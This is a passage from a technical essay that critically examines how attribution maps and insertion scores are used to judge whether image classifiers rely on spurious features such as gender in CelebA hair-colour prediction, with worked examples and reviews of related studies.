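| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
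|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.90 ± 8.69 | 94.90 | 62.90 ± 0.10 | 87.70 |
| Group DRO | 59.44 ± 5.98 | 94.96 | 63.60 ± 0.17 | 87.60 |
| Score matching | 59.78 ± 7.56 | 93.46 | 58.19 ± 1.55 | 85.64 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 82.66 ± 3.63 | 92.12 | 58.18 ± 1.22 | 85.50 |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 85.62 ± 5.36 | 92.30 | 63.78 ± 2.83 | 86.48 |
| Their penalty with group DRO | 82.98 ± 4.69 | 93.62 | 73.82 ± 2.27 | 90.52 |

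On CelebA, their penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost 36 points and lowered overall accuracy by less than three. The older input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy nearly as much. The ranges for the two methods overlap between about 80% and 86%, and the gap of 2.96 points amounts to about five of the 180 blond men in the test set. If the ± figures are standard deviations across training runs, a gap of this size would need roughly 20 runs of each method to reach twice its standard error.

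The networks with penalties also used a learning rate one tenth that of the standard and group DRO networks. A lower rate changes the parameters less over the same number of passes, somewhat like stopping early. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, stopping early greatly improved group DRO, so its 59.44% in the table probably understates what the method can do.

Yang and colleagues also re-weighted each training batch so that the four groups counted equally. They describe this after the settings for all the ResNets and mention no exceptions, so they seem to have done it for the standard network too. Re-weighting could explain a good part of the differences between rows if they used it for only some of the networks, but it can't explain them if they used it for all. The score-matching result suggests that neither the learning rate nor the re-weighting fully explains the differences, since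 that network apparently had the same settings as the other penalised ones and reached only 59.78%.

Even if accuracy on blond men really improved, the cause would still be unknown, so Yang and colleagues use attribution maps and insertion scores to connect the improvement to gender.

### The maps and scores for hair and gender

They played the game on an all-zero canvas and recorded the fractional output change, presumably the output as a fraction of its value for the full photograph. Their figures compare the maps and scores of a standard network, an input-gradient network and their own, for faces from CelebA and birds from Waterbirds. Their network scores higher, and they conclude that it has suppressed gender and promoted hair.

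The paper calls the samples in its figures representative but gives no average score for either dataset. Selected pictures can illustrate a difference but can't show how common it is. If the paper's network scored higher than the standard one on only half of CelebA's 19,962 test photographs, there would still be almost 10,000 favourable examples to choose from.

The Waterbirds results are a reason for caution. The selected pictures also have higher insertion scores under the new penalty, but worst-group accuracy was 63.78%, compared with 62.90% for the standard network, a difference well within the range of variation. If the higher scores had reflected much less reliance on the background, accuracy on birds over the wrong background should have improved noticeably.

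Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no reliable way to measure how far a model has suppressed a spurious correlation in natural images. In the same paper, they use SmoothGrad instead of IG for CIFAR, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. They avoid IG there because the right reference image is ambiguous for natural images. Portraits are also natural images, so the same objection applies to the hair maps.

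In a later paper, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) largely avoid both problems by planting the spurious feature themselves. They attached a pattern to some training pictures of one class and compared accuracy on pictures with and without it. An ImageNet network scored 91.66% with the pattern and 81.25% without. Editing the network's weights lowered the first figure to 83.33% and left the second unchanged. They also used the picture with the pattern as the IG baseline for the clean one, which removes the ambiguity about the reference. A small accuracy gap is not enough by itself, though. On CIFAR-10, a rival method reduced the gap to 0.23 points, but accuracy on both sets of pictures fell to about 17%.

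### Two models with the same score

Suppose again that a portrait has four equal regions: hair, face, clothing and background. Model H gives "blond" a probability of 0.1 until the hair is visible and 0.9 afterwards. Model G does the same with the face and ignores the hair. A faithful map ranks the hair first for H and the face first for G, so both models score 0.8.

Both scores are correct as grades for the maps, since each map gives the highest ranks to the pixels its model uses. But the scores are the same for a model that uses only hair and one that uses only the face.

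The model that relies on gender can even score higher. Suppose hair covers 25% of the picture and lips cover 1%, and the program inserts pixels in small steps. One classifier needs to see all the hair before its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and another needs only the lips, because it detects lipstick. With faithful maps, their scores are

$$0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.70 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.89 .$$

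The insertion game gives a higher score to a model that can reach its answer from few pixels, and a spurious cue may well be smaller than the legitimate one. Someone who took the higher score as a sign of less reliance on gender would wrongly choose the lipstick detector.

A difference in scores can also come from the maps alone. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) reports average insertion scores of 0.282 with Grad-CAM maps and 0.456 with LIME maps for the same adversarially trained ResNet-50. Using the same method for every model doesn't remove this problem, because a method may work better on some models than on others.

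Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared 12 networks and nine attribution methods in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. Gradient-based maps, including integrated gradients (IG), located the main object significantly better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, while Grad-CAM and similar maps showed no significant difference. A penalty that smooths a hair-colour classifier's gradients could likewise produce cleaner IG maps and a higher insertion score without changing whether the classifier relies on gender.

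### Confidence

Suppose a third model uses only hair, like H, but its probability rises to 0.7 instead of 0.9. With a perfect map its score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.1+0.7}{2} + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7\right) = 0.625,$$

compared with 0.8 for H. If the canvas counts as 0 and the full photograph as 1, both models score 0.875.

Nourelahi and colleagues observed this effect in real networks. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 on images it classified correctly, while the adversarially trained one had an average of 0.56. Ordinary networks scored better at insertion for every type of map, while adversarially trained networks scored better at deletion, where low probabilities help. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. In one example, two versions of GoogLeNet had very similar maps for a picture of a pay phone, but the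 ordinary version scored better at insertion and the adversarially trained one scored better at deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either game to compare models whose confidence differs.

Confidence probably doesn't explain the scores that Yang and colleagues report. If their penalty made the network less confident, its raw insertion scores would tend to fall, but the reported scores rose. Dividing the output by its final value also removes most of the effect of a lower final probability. In the example, this gives 0.89 for both H and the less confident model.

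But rescaling can't remove every effect of confidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out that a change in calibration, the relation between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can alter scores from this kind of test. If a classifier's logit difference goes from −4 to 1, 4, 6 and 6 as four regions are inserted one at a time, halving both logits changes none of its answers and keeps the ranking in its IG map the same.

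| Scale | Original logits | Halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Probability, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Logit difference, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The rescaled logit difference is the only one of these scores that stays the same. A fraction of a single logit would be much less reliable. If the blond logit rises from 1 on the canvas to 5 for the photograph, the canvas provides 20% of the final output. Adding 5 to both logits changes no prediction, but the blond logit then rises from 6 to 10 and the canvas provides 60%. Yang and colleagues recorded fractions of logits in their CIFAR tests, and if they did so for CelebA, their scores have this problem. The weakness matters in practice because their penalty acts on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which rises and falls with any amount added to both.

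### Tolerance of incomplete pictures

Models also differ in how well they classify a partly filled image. Suppose the portrait is divided into eight equal pieces, two of which contain hair, and two models use only hair. One model gives "blond" a probability of 0.9 once either hair piece is inserted, while the other needs both. Their maps are equally faithful and rank the hair pieces first.

| Model | Own map | Average random order | Difference |
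|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either piece of hair | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Needs both pieces of hair | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The tolerant model scores higher, although neither model uses gender. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reading insertion curves relative to a random order, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) normalises its curves that way when it tests three models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the two hair models, subtracting the random score reverses the ranking instead of making their scores equal. The correction helps judge whether a map does better than chance on one model, but it doesn't make scores comparable across models.

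Real networks vary a great deal in how many different combinations of image patches can sustain their confidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence. They then removed patches from those sets one at a time and counted how many smaller sets still kept half of it. One version of the ConvNeXt network averaged 3,090 such sets per picture. Replacing its layer normalisation with batch normalisation, a different way of rescaling the values inside the network, cut the average to 673. A Swin transformer fell from 4,276 to 943 after the same change. Neither network became less accurate on ImageNet.

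Training can also change how well a model tolerates missing pixels. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned networks on pictures, blanking out a random patch half of the time. A ResNet-50's accuracy on complete pictures barely changed, from 76.12% to 76.92%, but its accuracy on pictures missing the patch whose removal did the most damage rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. A smoothness penalty might have a similar effect on a hair-colour classifier. The classifier's output would then rise earlier as pixels were inserted, whichever feature it used.

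Hesse and colleagues proposed a score that avoids some of these problems. They delete one patch at a time, measure how far the logit falls, and compute the rank correlation between those falls and the attribution on each patch. Halving the logits doesn't change the ranks, and fine-tuning has already exposed the network to pictures with a missing patch, so comparisons of map quality across models are much fairer. But G, which uses only the face, would still score as well as H, because its map correctly identifies which patch matters. The fine-tuning might also change how much a classifier relies on gender.

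### Training a model to raise its score

An insertion score depends on the model as well as the map, and Yoshikawa and Iwata improved it by changing the model. Ordinary training can't use the standard insertion game because it has a sharp cut-off between pixels that are in and pixels that are out. They replaced the cut-off with a gradual blend, so that each pixel is partly photograph and partly canvas depending on its attribution. This let them add a term to the training loss that rewards a high probability for the correct class at each step of the insertion game, and another that rewards a low probability during deletion.

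They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way and compared Grad-CAM scores for 1,000 test pictures before and after. Both scores improved for 57.8% of the pictures and both worsened for 6.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning improved both for 34.6% and worsened both for 11.1%. With suitable settings, the network was about as accurate as one with ordinary fine-tuning.

Yoshikawa and Iwata conclude that the explanations became more faithful, citing gains on a measure they had not trained for, the correlation between a region's attribution and the drop in confidence when that region is removed. This is reasonable evidence that the maps describe the new network better than they described the old one. But they note that their loss acts like training on randomly masked images, so some of the higher insertion score may reflect greater tolerance of missing pixels.

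For a hair-colour classifier, neither term in the loss favours hair over gender. A network could do well on both terms by basing its output on lipstick, as long as its maps highlighted the lips. The training would then produce a model that had an excellent insertion score but relied on gender as much as before, or more.

### Reading the map and the score together

The investigator learns more from the check by looking at both the score and the location of the top pixels. The map of H highlights hair and the map of G highlights the face, which distinguishes the two models if the maps are right, and the score tests whether they are. A map can highlight blond hair merely because the hair is bright and the baseline is black. That explanation becomes less convincing if the model's output rises sharply when the hair is inserted, because the output has responded to those pixels.

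On the faces shown in Yang and colleagues' paper, the top-ranked pixels lie more on the hair for their network than for the standard one, and inserting them restores the output sooner. Read most favourably, these results suggest that hair alone comes closer to producing the answer in their network. They don't show that the network doesn't use gender, since a model that predicts "blond" from either the hair or the face alone would also respond as soon as the hair appeared.

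Even a good map and a high insertion score can mislead, as with a photograph of a blond man. Let the classifier be *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, and suppose the face reveals that he is a man. A signed IG map for "blond" ranks the hair first and the face last. *z* starts at −1, rises to 3 when the hair is inserted, stays there through the clothing and background, and drops to −2 when the face is inserted. The corresponding probabilities of "blond" are 0.27, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.12.

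The top pixels show hair and the insertion score is 0.76, yet the classifier relies heavily on gender and gets the answer wrong. A classifier that computes 4*h* − 1, with no term for gender, would score 0.87. The two classifiers' insertion curves differ only at the last step. In a game with hundreds of steps, a drop near the end would lower the score very little, so an investigator should look at the whole curve and at the most negative pixels in the map.

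Yang and colleagues say they sorted the output changes on CelebA and Waterbirds to make comparison easier. Sorting the photographs would do no harm, but sorting the values along each curve would make every curve rise steadily and hide any drop caused by a man's face.

For a claim about gender, the most useful report would cover every blond man in the test set and several training runs of each model. It would give the fraction of the top-ranked pixels that lie on hair, the model's output once those pixels are inserted, and any later drop in that output as the face appears.

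### Inserting regions in a fixed order

H and G get the same score because each game follows a different map. Using one order for both models removes that difference. Jiang and colleagues published a method close to this, which they call cross-testing. They compute a map on one network, use it to decide the order of insertion for a second network, and record the second network's output. To allow for differences in confidence, they rescale the score *s* as

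$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b},$$

where *t* is the second network's average confidence on the original pictures and *b* its average on fully blurred ones.

On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, maps from older convolutional networks gave high scores on every type of network, while maps from ConvNeXt networks gave much lower scores on the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. Differences in tolerance could also contribute, because their formula adjusts only for the two ends of the curve.

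Cross-testing would separate H from G, but not as sharply as possible. H's map gives no attribution to the face, clothing or background, so the face could be inserted second, third or last. G would score 0.4 on average over those three positions. An investigator who already has region masks doesn't need the map and can insert hair first and the face last, which gives H a score of 0.8 and G a score of 0.2.

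Playing the game in the opposite order as well makes it possible to recognise models that use both regions:

| The model answers "blond" when it sees | Own map | Hair first, face last | Face first, hair last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both hair and face | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Either hair or face | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Three of the four models have the same score with their own maps, but each model has a different pair of scores in the last two columns. The insertion order no longer depends on an attribution method, so the comparison also doesn't depend on the choice of IG baseline or on whether IG works better on one model than another. The models still differ in confidence and tolerance, so rescaling the scores and comparing the full curves is worthwhile.

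The fixed order tests whole regions, however, and hair contains signs of gender. Suppose *m* in *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1 stands for short hair instead of a man's face. Inserting the hair region then reveals colour and length together, so the output reaches its final value immediately, as it would for a model that used only colour. The cut edge of the inserted hair also makes its length easier to see. Hesse and colleagues warn that masks that follow an image's content can add information in this way. They prove that a mask chosen independently of the class can't reveal the class through its shape.

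CelebA's portraits are aligned, so an investigator could instead insert a rectangle of the same size at the crown of every head. That would show the colour of the hair but very little of its length. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a model may need to see more hair than the rectangle contains. For example, a classifier that computes *z* = 20*a* − 4, where *a* is the fraction of the picture covered by blond hair, gives a score of −3 when the rectangle is filled with blond hair and covers 5% of the picture. It would output "dark" until more blond hair appeared, although it uses no information from the face.

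## Trying the check on models whose reliance is known

When the check flags a hair-colour classifier as relying on gender, the value of that result depends on two rates. The hit rate is the fraction of models relying on gender that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of other models that it flags. Suppose half of all such classifiers rely on gender and the hit rate is 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a flagged model has an 80% chance of relying on gender. With a false-alarm rate of 70%, the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% before the check.

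A high hit rate proves little without a low false-alarm rate, since a check that flagged every model would have a hit rate of 100%. Measuring both rates requires models whose reliance is already known, which we don't know for an ordinary classifier trained on CelebA. BlockMNIST can reveal false alarms because its null block is uninformative, but it has no spurious signal to detect. Researchers therefore plant a signal in the training pictures, then add it to new pictures to confirm which models respond to it.

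### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested four attribution methods in this way, including integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age categories, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To make a model rely on a spurious signal, they gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on pictures from the pre-puberty class.

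They then measured how strongly each model responded. They took pictures without the signal that the model had not assigned to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{marked class after adding the signal} \mid \text{another class before}).$$

Models with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and models with scores below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal. Models between these limits counted as neither, so the experiment compares clear cases. A real hair-colour classifier could easily fall in between.

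The spurious score fits the definition of reliance because it measures the effect of changing the feature and nothing else in the picture. The earlier classifier *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, where *h* stands for blond hair and *m* for being a man, shows why the limit has to hold for every class. Changing *m* to 1 changes its answer to "dark" for every woman it calls blond, so being a man has a score of 1 as a signal for "dark". The classifier calls all 68,261 men in the training set dark, and changing *m* to 0 would change its answer for only the 1,387 who are blond, so being a woman has a score of only 0.02 as a signal for "blond".

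### How closely the maps matched the correct one

If a model answers "pre-puberty" because of the tag, the correct map should put all its attribution on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with this ideal using the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two pictures of random noise scored below 0.00023.

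They made four comparisons. The first measures detection of a known signal by comparing a spurious model's map of a tagged picture with the correct map, so high similarity is good. The next two measure false alarms, so low similarity is better. One compares a normal model's map of a tagged picture with the map that would be correct for a spurious model, and the other compares the normal and spurious models' maps directly. The fourth, called cause for concern, compares the two models' maps of an untagged picture. If the maps look alike, someone who has only untagged pictures gets no warning.

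These were the results for IG and the tag:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and correct map, tagged picture | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model and the same correct map, tagged picture | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Normal and spurious models, tagged picture | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Normal and spurious models, untagged picture | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

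Normal models largely ignored the tag, yet their maps matched the "uses the tag" map nearly as well as the maps in the first row did. This weakens the first row's results, which look encouraging on their own, at least for hands and dogs. The gap between the first two rows is 0.21 for hands, 0.06 for knees and 0.02 for dogs. If we treat the published standard errors as independent, the dog gap has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could be zero.

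No single cut-off would work for all three tasks. On these averages, flagging every model with a match above 0.6 would give the right result for both hand models, but it would miss the knee model that relies on the tag and flag the dog model that doesn't.

The black baseline may have contributed to the false alarms, since it favours bright features such as the tag. It can't be the main cause, though, because plain gradient maps have no baseline and their false-alarm figures were similar (0.56, 0.42 and 0.76). The similarity index may also have inflated the figures, because the correct map is blank almost everywhere and a map can score as similar just by being blank in the same places. Finally, the tag may have shifted a normal model's output slightly without changing its answer, in which case some attribution on the tag would be correct.

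Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It matched the correct map best, at 0.81, 0.76 and 0.88, and would have ranked first on hits alone. But it also had the highest false-alarm figures against that map, at 0.61, 0.63 and 0.81.

The results on untagged pictures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal an unknown tag, but 0.35 is a weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' maps differed considerably. Two normal models trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and without the similarity score for such a pair, we can't tell whether reliance on the tag explains the difference. An investigator also usually has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with.

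These experiments tested only the maps. The insertion game might have caught some of the false alarms. Suppose the maps of a normal and a spurious model both rank the tag first, and the game starts from a flat canvas. Inserting the tag should immediately raise the spurious model's output for the marked class but hardly change the normal model's. The total score might not show this difference, so the investigator would need to check the output just after the tag appears.

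*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* also uses planted signals. A backdoor is a trigger pattern that someone hides in the training images so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The experimenter knows where the trigger is, so they know where attribution should fall. This allows a fair comparison of attribution methods, but a method that locates a trigger well may do worse on a feature without a distinct outline.

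### Blur, and why gender resembles it

The background blur was such a feature. The IG maps' similarity to the correct map was only 0.19 for hands, 0.17 for knees and 0.31 for dogs, although the models' answers depended on the blur. The other methods did about as badly. Results for stripes were similar to those for the tag, so the difficulty was specific to blur. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, because another table in the paper gives 0.49 for IG on blurred hand X-rays, under a measure the paper doesn't define.

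The standard used to judge the maps may explain part of the low match. For blur, the correct map covers the whole background, but a network could recognise blur from a few places where edges would normally be sharp. A map that highlighted only those places would be faithful to the network but still match the standard poorly.

A tag has its own pixels, looks the same in every picture and can be cut out. Blur occupies the same pixels as the background it alters, so an attribution map cannot show which of the two the classifier relies on.

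Gender has the same problem as the blur, and it is worse in one respect, because the blur stayed out of the hand or the dog while signs of gender extend into the hair, which a hair-colour classifier should use. These signs also differ from person to person. One man may have a beard, another a receding hairline, and a third only a heavier jaw. Some individual cues, such as lipstick, are more like a tag. Lipstick is small, brightly coloured and always on the mouth, so a map should show reliance on it more clearly than reliance on gender as a whole.

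Unlike an unexpected blur, gender is a signal the investigator already suspects. When a visible signal is known in advance, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making attribution maps for the class associated with it, using pictures that contain the signal. For a hair-colour classifier, that means maps for "dark" on photographs of men and for "blond" on photographs of women. The investigator could still easily overlook an unsuspected cue, such as the colour of the studio backdrop.

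### Why better maps cannot remove the problem entirely

A better attribution method might produce fewer false alarms, but the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what any complete and linear method, such as IG, can guarantee. For models as flexible as neural networks, no rule that uses only the map from such a method can guarantee a hit rate above its false-alarm rate when it is used to infer how the model responds to small changes to the photograph.

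A small invented example shows why. Suppose a classifier's evidence for "dark" depends only on how heavy the jaw looks, on a scale where a black picture has a value of 0, a typical woman 0.5 and the man in the photograph 1. Here are three possible models, whose outputs change in straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Black picture | Woman's jaw | Man's jaw | IG for the jaw | Effect of giving the man a woman's jaw |
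|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | +2 |

Only the jaw affects the output, so every model's map assigns it the whole difference of 2. Model A responds equally to a man's jaw and a woman's. Model B gives more evidence for "dark" when the jaw is a man's, and model C gives less. Their maps are identical, so any rule based on the maps that flags B must also flag A. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate must therefore be equal for this pair.

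This follows from completeness and linearity. Model A is model B plus a bump that adds 1 at the woman's jaw and nothing at either end of the path. By completeness, the bump's attributions sum to zero, and since the bump depends only on the jaw, IG gives the jaw zero for it. By linearity, A's map is B's map plus the bump's, so the two models have the same map. Adding bumps of this kind to a model can change its behaviour near the photograph without changing its map.

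An investigator can get around the theorem in several ways. If she knew that the output changed at a constant rate along the path, as it does in B, she could work out the effect of the edit exactly from the attribution. The edit covers half the path, so its effect would be half of 2. Using the woman's jaw as the baseline would also separate the three models, with attributions of 0, 1 and −2, because the map would then be based on the same comparison as the question, though a real photograph has many features that interact. The most direct way is to run each model on the edited picture, which provides information that the map doesn't contain.

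The theorem also does not imply that trained networks behave like its worst cases. IG's averages for spurious and normal models differed clearly on the hand X-rays but barely differed on the dog photographs. Only experiments can show which of these cases a hair-colour classifier resembles.

### A shortcut that is missing from the picture

A model can also make mistakes because a cue it relies on is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one such picture, a Grad-CAM map mostly highlighted the sheep, so someone looking at the map would have no reason to suspect a red square.

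Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training pictures instead. They calculated how each picture would push the network's parameters θ if the network trained on it, and compared the directions:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big),$$

where *L* is the loss on each picture. The training pictures most similar to the misclassified sheep by this measure were sheep with red squares. The gradient of *S* with respect to a training picture's pixels then gives a map of that picture, and this map highlighted the square. This is a single illustrated case, but they also report that the square received more attribution as they put it in a larger share of the training pictures and accuracy on sheep fell.

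They evaluated the new maps with a test similar to the insertion game. For each of 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures from CIFAR-10, they kept only the highest-ranked pixels of the training picture and trained the network on it for one step. Keeping the top 20% lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. When they kept 70%, the advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically clear.

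The hair-colour equivalent would be a classifier that answers "blond" only when it detects lipstick. It would fail on a blond man without lipstick, and an ordinary map of his photograph would have no lipstick to highlight. His lips might get some attribution, but so would almost anybody's. Maps of blond women wearing lipstick would be more informative, which agrees with the advice to use pictures that contain the signal.

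An IG baseline showing the same man in lipstick could also reveal the effect, but the investigator would have to think of lipstick first.

### Clustering many maps

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps one at a time, and a cue may show up in only some of them. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, addresses this by sorting maps into groups that look alike, in the hope that each group corresponds to one way of reaching an answer. It gives every pair of maps *h_i* and *h_j* a similarity, for instance

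$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. From these similarities it computes a few coordinates for each picture, so that pictures with similar maps lie close together. A person then examines the clusters and decides which cue each one reflects.

Delzer and Bender tested how well this works on deliberately biased datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and the rarest groups had only 10. They computed the maps with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. They compared the groups SpRAy found with the true ones. In this table, "accuracy" means the share of the pictures SpRAy placed in a rare group that did belong there.

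| Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy in rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 82% to 100% |
| Smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable groups |

SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, and 6 of them (20%) belonged there. The true group had 10 pictures, so SpRAy found 60% of them. It also wrongly included 24 of the 490 unsmiling people with a faint watermark, a false-alarm rate of about 5%. When the true group is this small, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. For the watermark, only one of the two versions of the dataset gave usable groups, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which one.

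For blond hair, both versions failed. One had roughly CelebA's proportions, with 250 dark-haired women, 250 dark-haired men, 490 blond women and 10 blond men. The maps often clustered by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. If so, the clusters may have revealed a second spurious feature, but nobody had labelled the backgrounds, so they couldn't check.

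The maps may not be the only reason for the failure on gender. The networks trained on blond hair classified 38% and 41% of their worst group correctly, compared with 2% for one of the brightness networks and 7% for the matching watermark network. They probably relied less on gender than the others did on their simpler cues, which would leave less for a map to show. Ten blond men may also be too few, and too different from one another, to form a cluster. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and nobody confirmed that the networks relied on gender by changing it in the images.

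SpRAy should in principle have an advantage over ordinary maps for gender. It can use attribution inside the network, where features that share pixels may activate different units, so it could separate hair colour from hair length even though both lie on the hair. But finding the right layer took a lot of trial and error. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, and a person outlined the successful ones by eye. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have repeated some of their results.

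The heatmaps do better in selected photographs, where they plainly highlight the planted watermark. A bold watermark counts towards "smiling", sometimes while the network ignores the mouth, and counts against "not smiling" when the person isn't smiling. A single map like this could alert a viewer who knew nothing about the watermark, because the corner of a portrait shouldn't matter.

### Audits that found real artefacts

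Much of the confidence in attribution maps comes from audits in which a map highlighted something obviously irrelevant. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) report finding and reducing reliance on artefacts in four medical datasets: photographs of skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some artefacts were planted and others were already in the data. Sticking plasters are a well-known example. They appear mainly beside harmless skin lesions, so a network can learn to treat them as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

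Their procedure gives people a large role. It looks for unusual explanations or unusual patterns inside the network and shows them to experts, who decide whether they reflect medicine or an artefact. From a few confirmed examples, it finds a direction **v** in the network's internal activations that separates pictures with the artefact from pictures without it. Every other picture then gets a score,

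$$s = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x),$$

where **a**(*x*) is the list of activations for picture *x*. People check the pictures with the highest scores, correct the labels and compute the direction again. This greatly reduces the search, and a later step retrains or edits the model and tests it again, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the maps alone.

Such audits show that maps can lead people to real faults. They provide less evidence about the false-alarm rate, because measuring it would require running the same procedure on models known to be free of artefacts. Many of the best-known artefacts found this way, such as plasters, rulers and text, also have clear outlines. Pahde and colleagues recognise that others are harder to isolate. A slight colour shift from a scanner has no specific location in the image, and a network may represent the colours of a dangerous lesion together with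 natural variation in skin tone. It could also represent hair colour and gender together.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid both gradients and filler colours. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, here 196 of them, and processes each as a separate item called a token. It can therefore run with a token missing. They remove one token at a time and record the fall in confidence, Δ, then compare patches outside a box drawn around the object with patches inside it:

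$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average } \Delta \text{ outside the box}}{\text{average } \Delta \text{ inside the box}}.$$

They treat a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. In certain classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they report many pictures where several models depended strongly on something outside the box, including watermarks. They also found that networks with the same design differed considerably depending on their training.

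Each Δ measures a real change in the model's output, so it is firmer evidence of dependence than a gradient map. Like the deletion game, the test can miss a cue that appears in more than one place. It also treats anything outside the box as spurious and anything inside as legitimate. With a box around the hair, it would correctly treat a beard as spurious, but it might do the same with the eyebrows, which can legitimately help to judge hair colour. It would treat hair length as legitimate.

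### People using the maps

A person has to judge the model from the maps, and Adebayo and colleagues tested this step too. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. They randomly assigned participants to do this with or without a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

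The attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, so the study did not test IG. The second kind of explanation was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It finds a direction for the concept in the network's activations, much as Pahde and colleagues do for an artefact, and measures how the class's output changes along it. The third listed the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. These were the median ratings:

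| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warned | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning that there might be a spurious signal, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. With the warning, only the group using TCAV did, giving a median rating of 2. The group using SmoothGrad maps, also warned, gave a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale.

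The maps were still of some use. People who saw them gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions rated the spurious model at least as highly as the normal one. For people who had been warned, TCAV also produced a one-point difference, from 3 to 2. It led them to reject the spurious model partly because they were less willing to recommend the normal model too. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and may hide other differences in the ratings.

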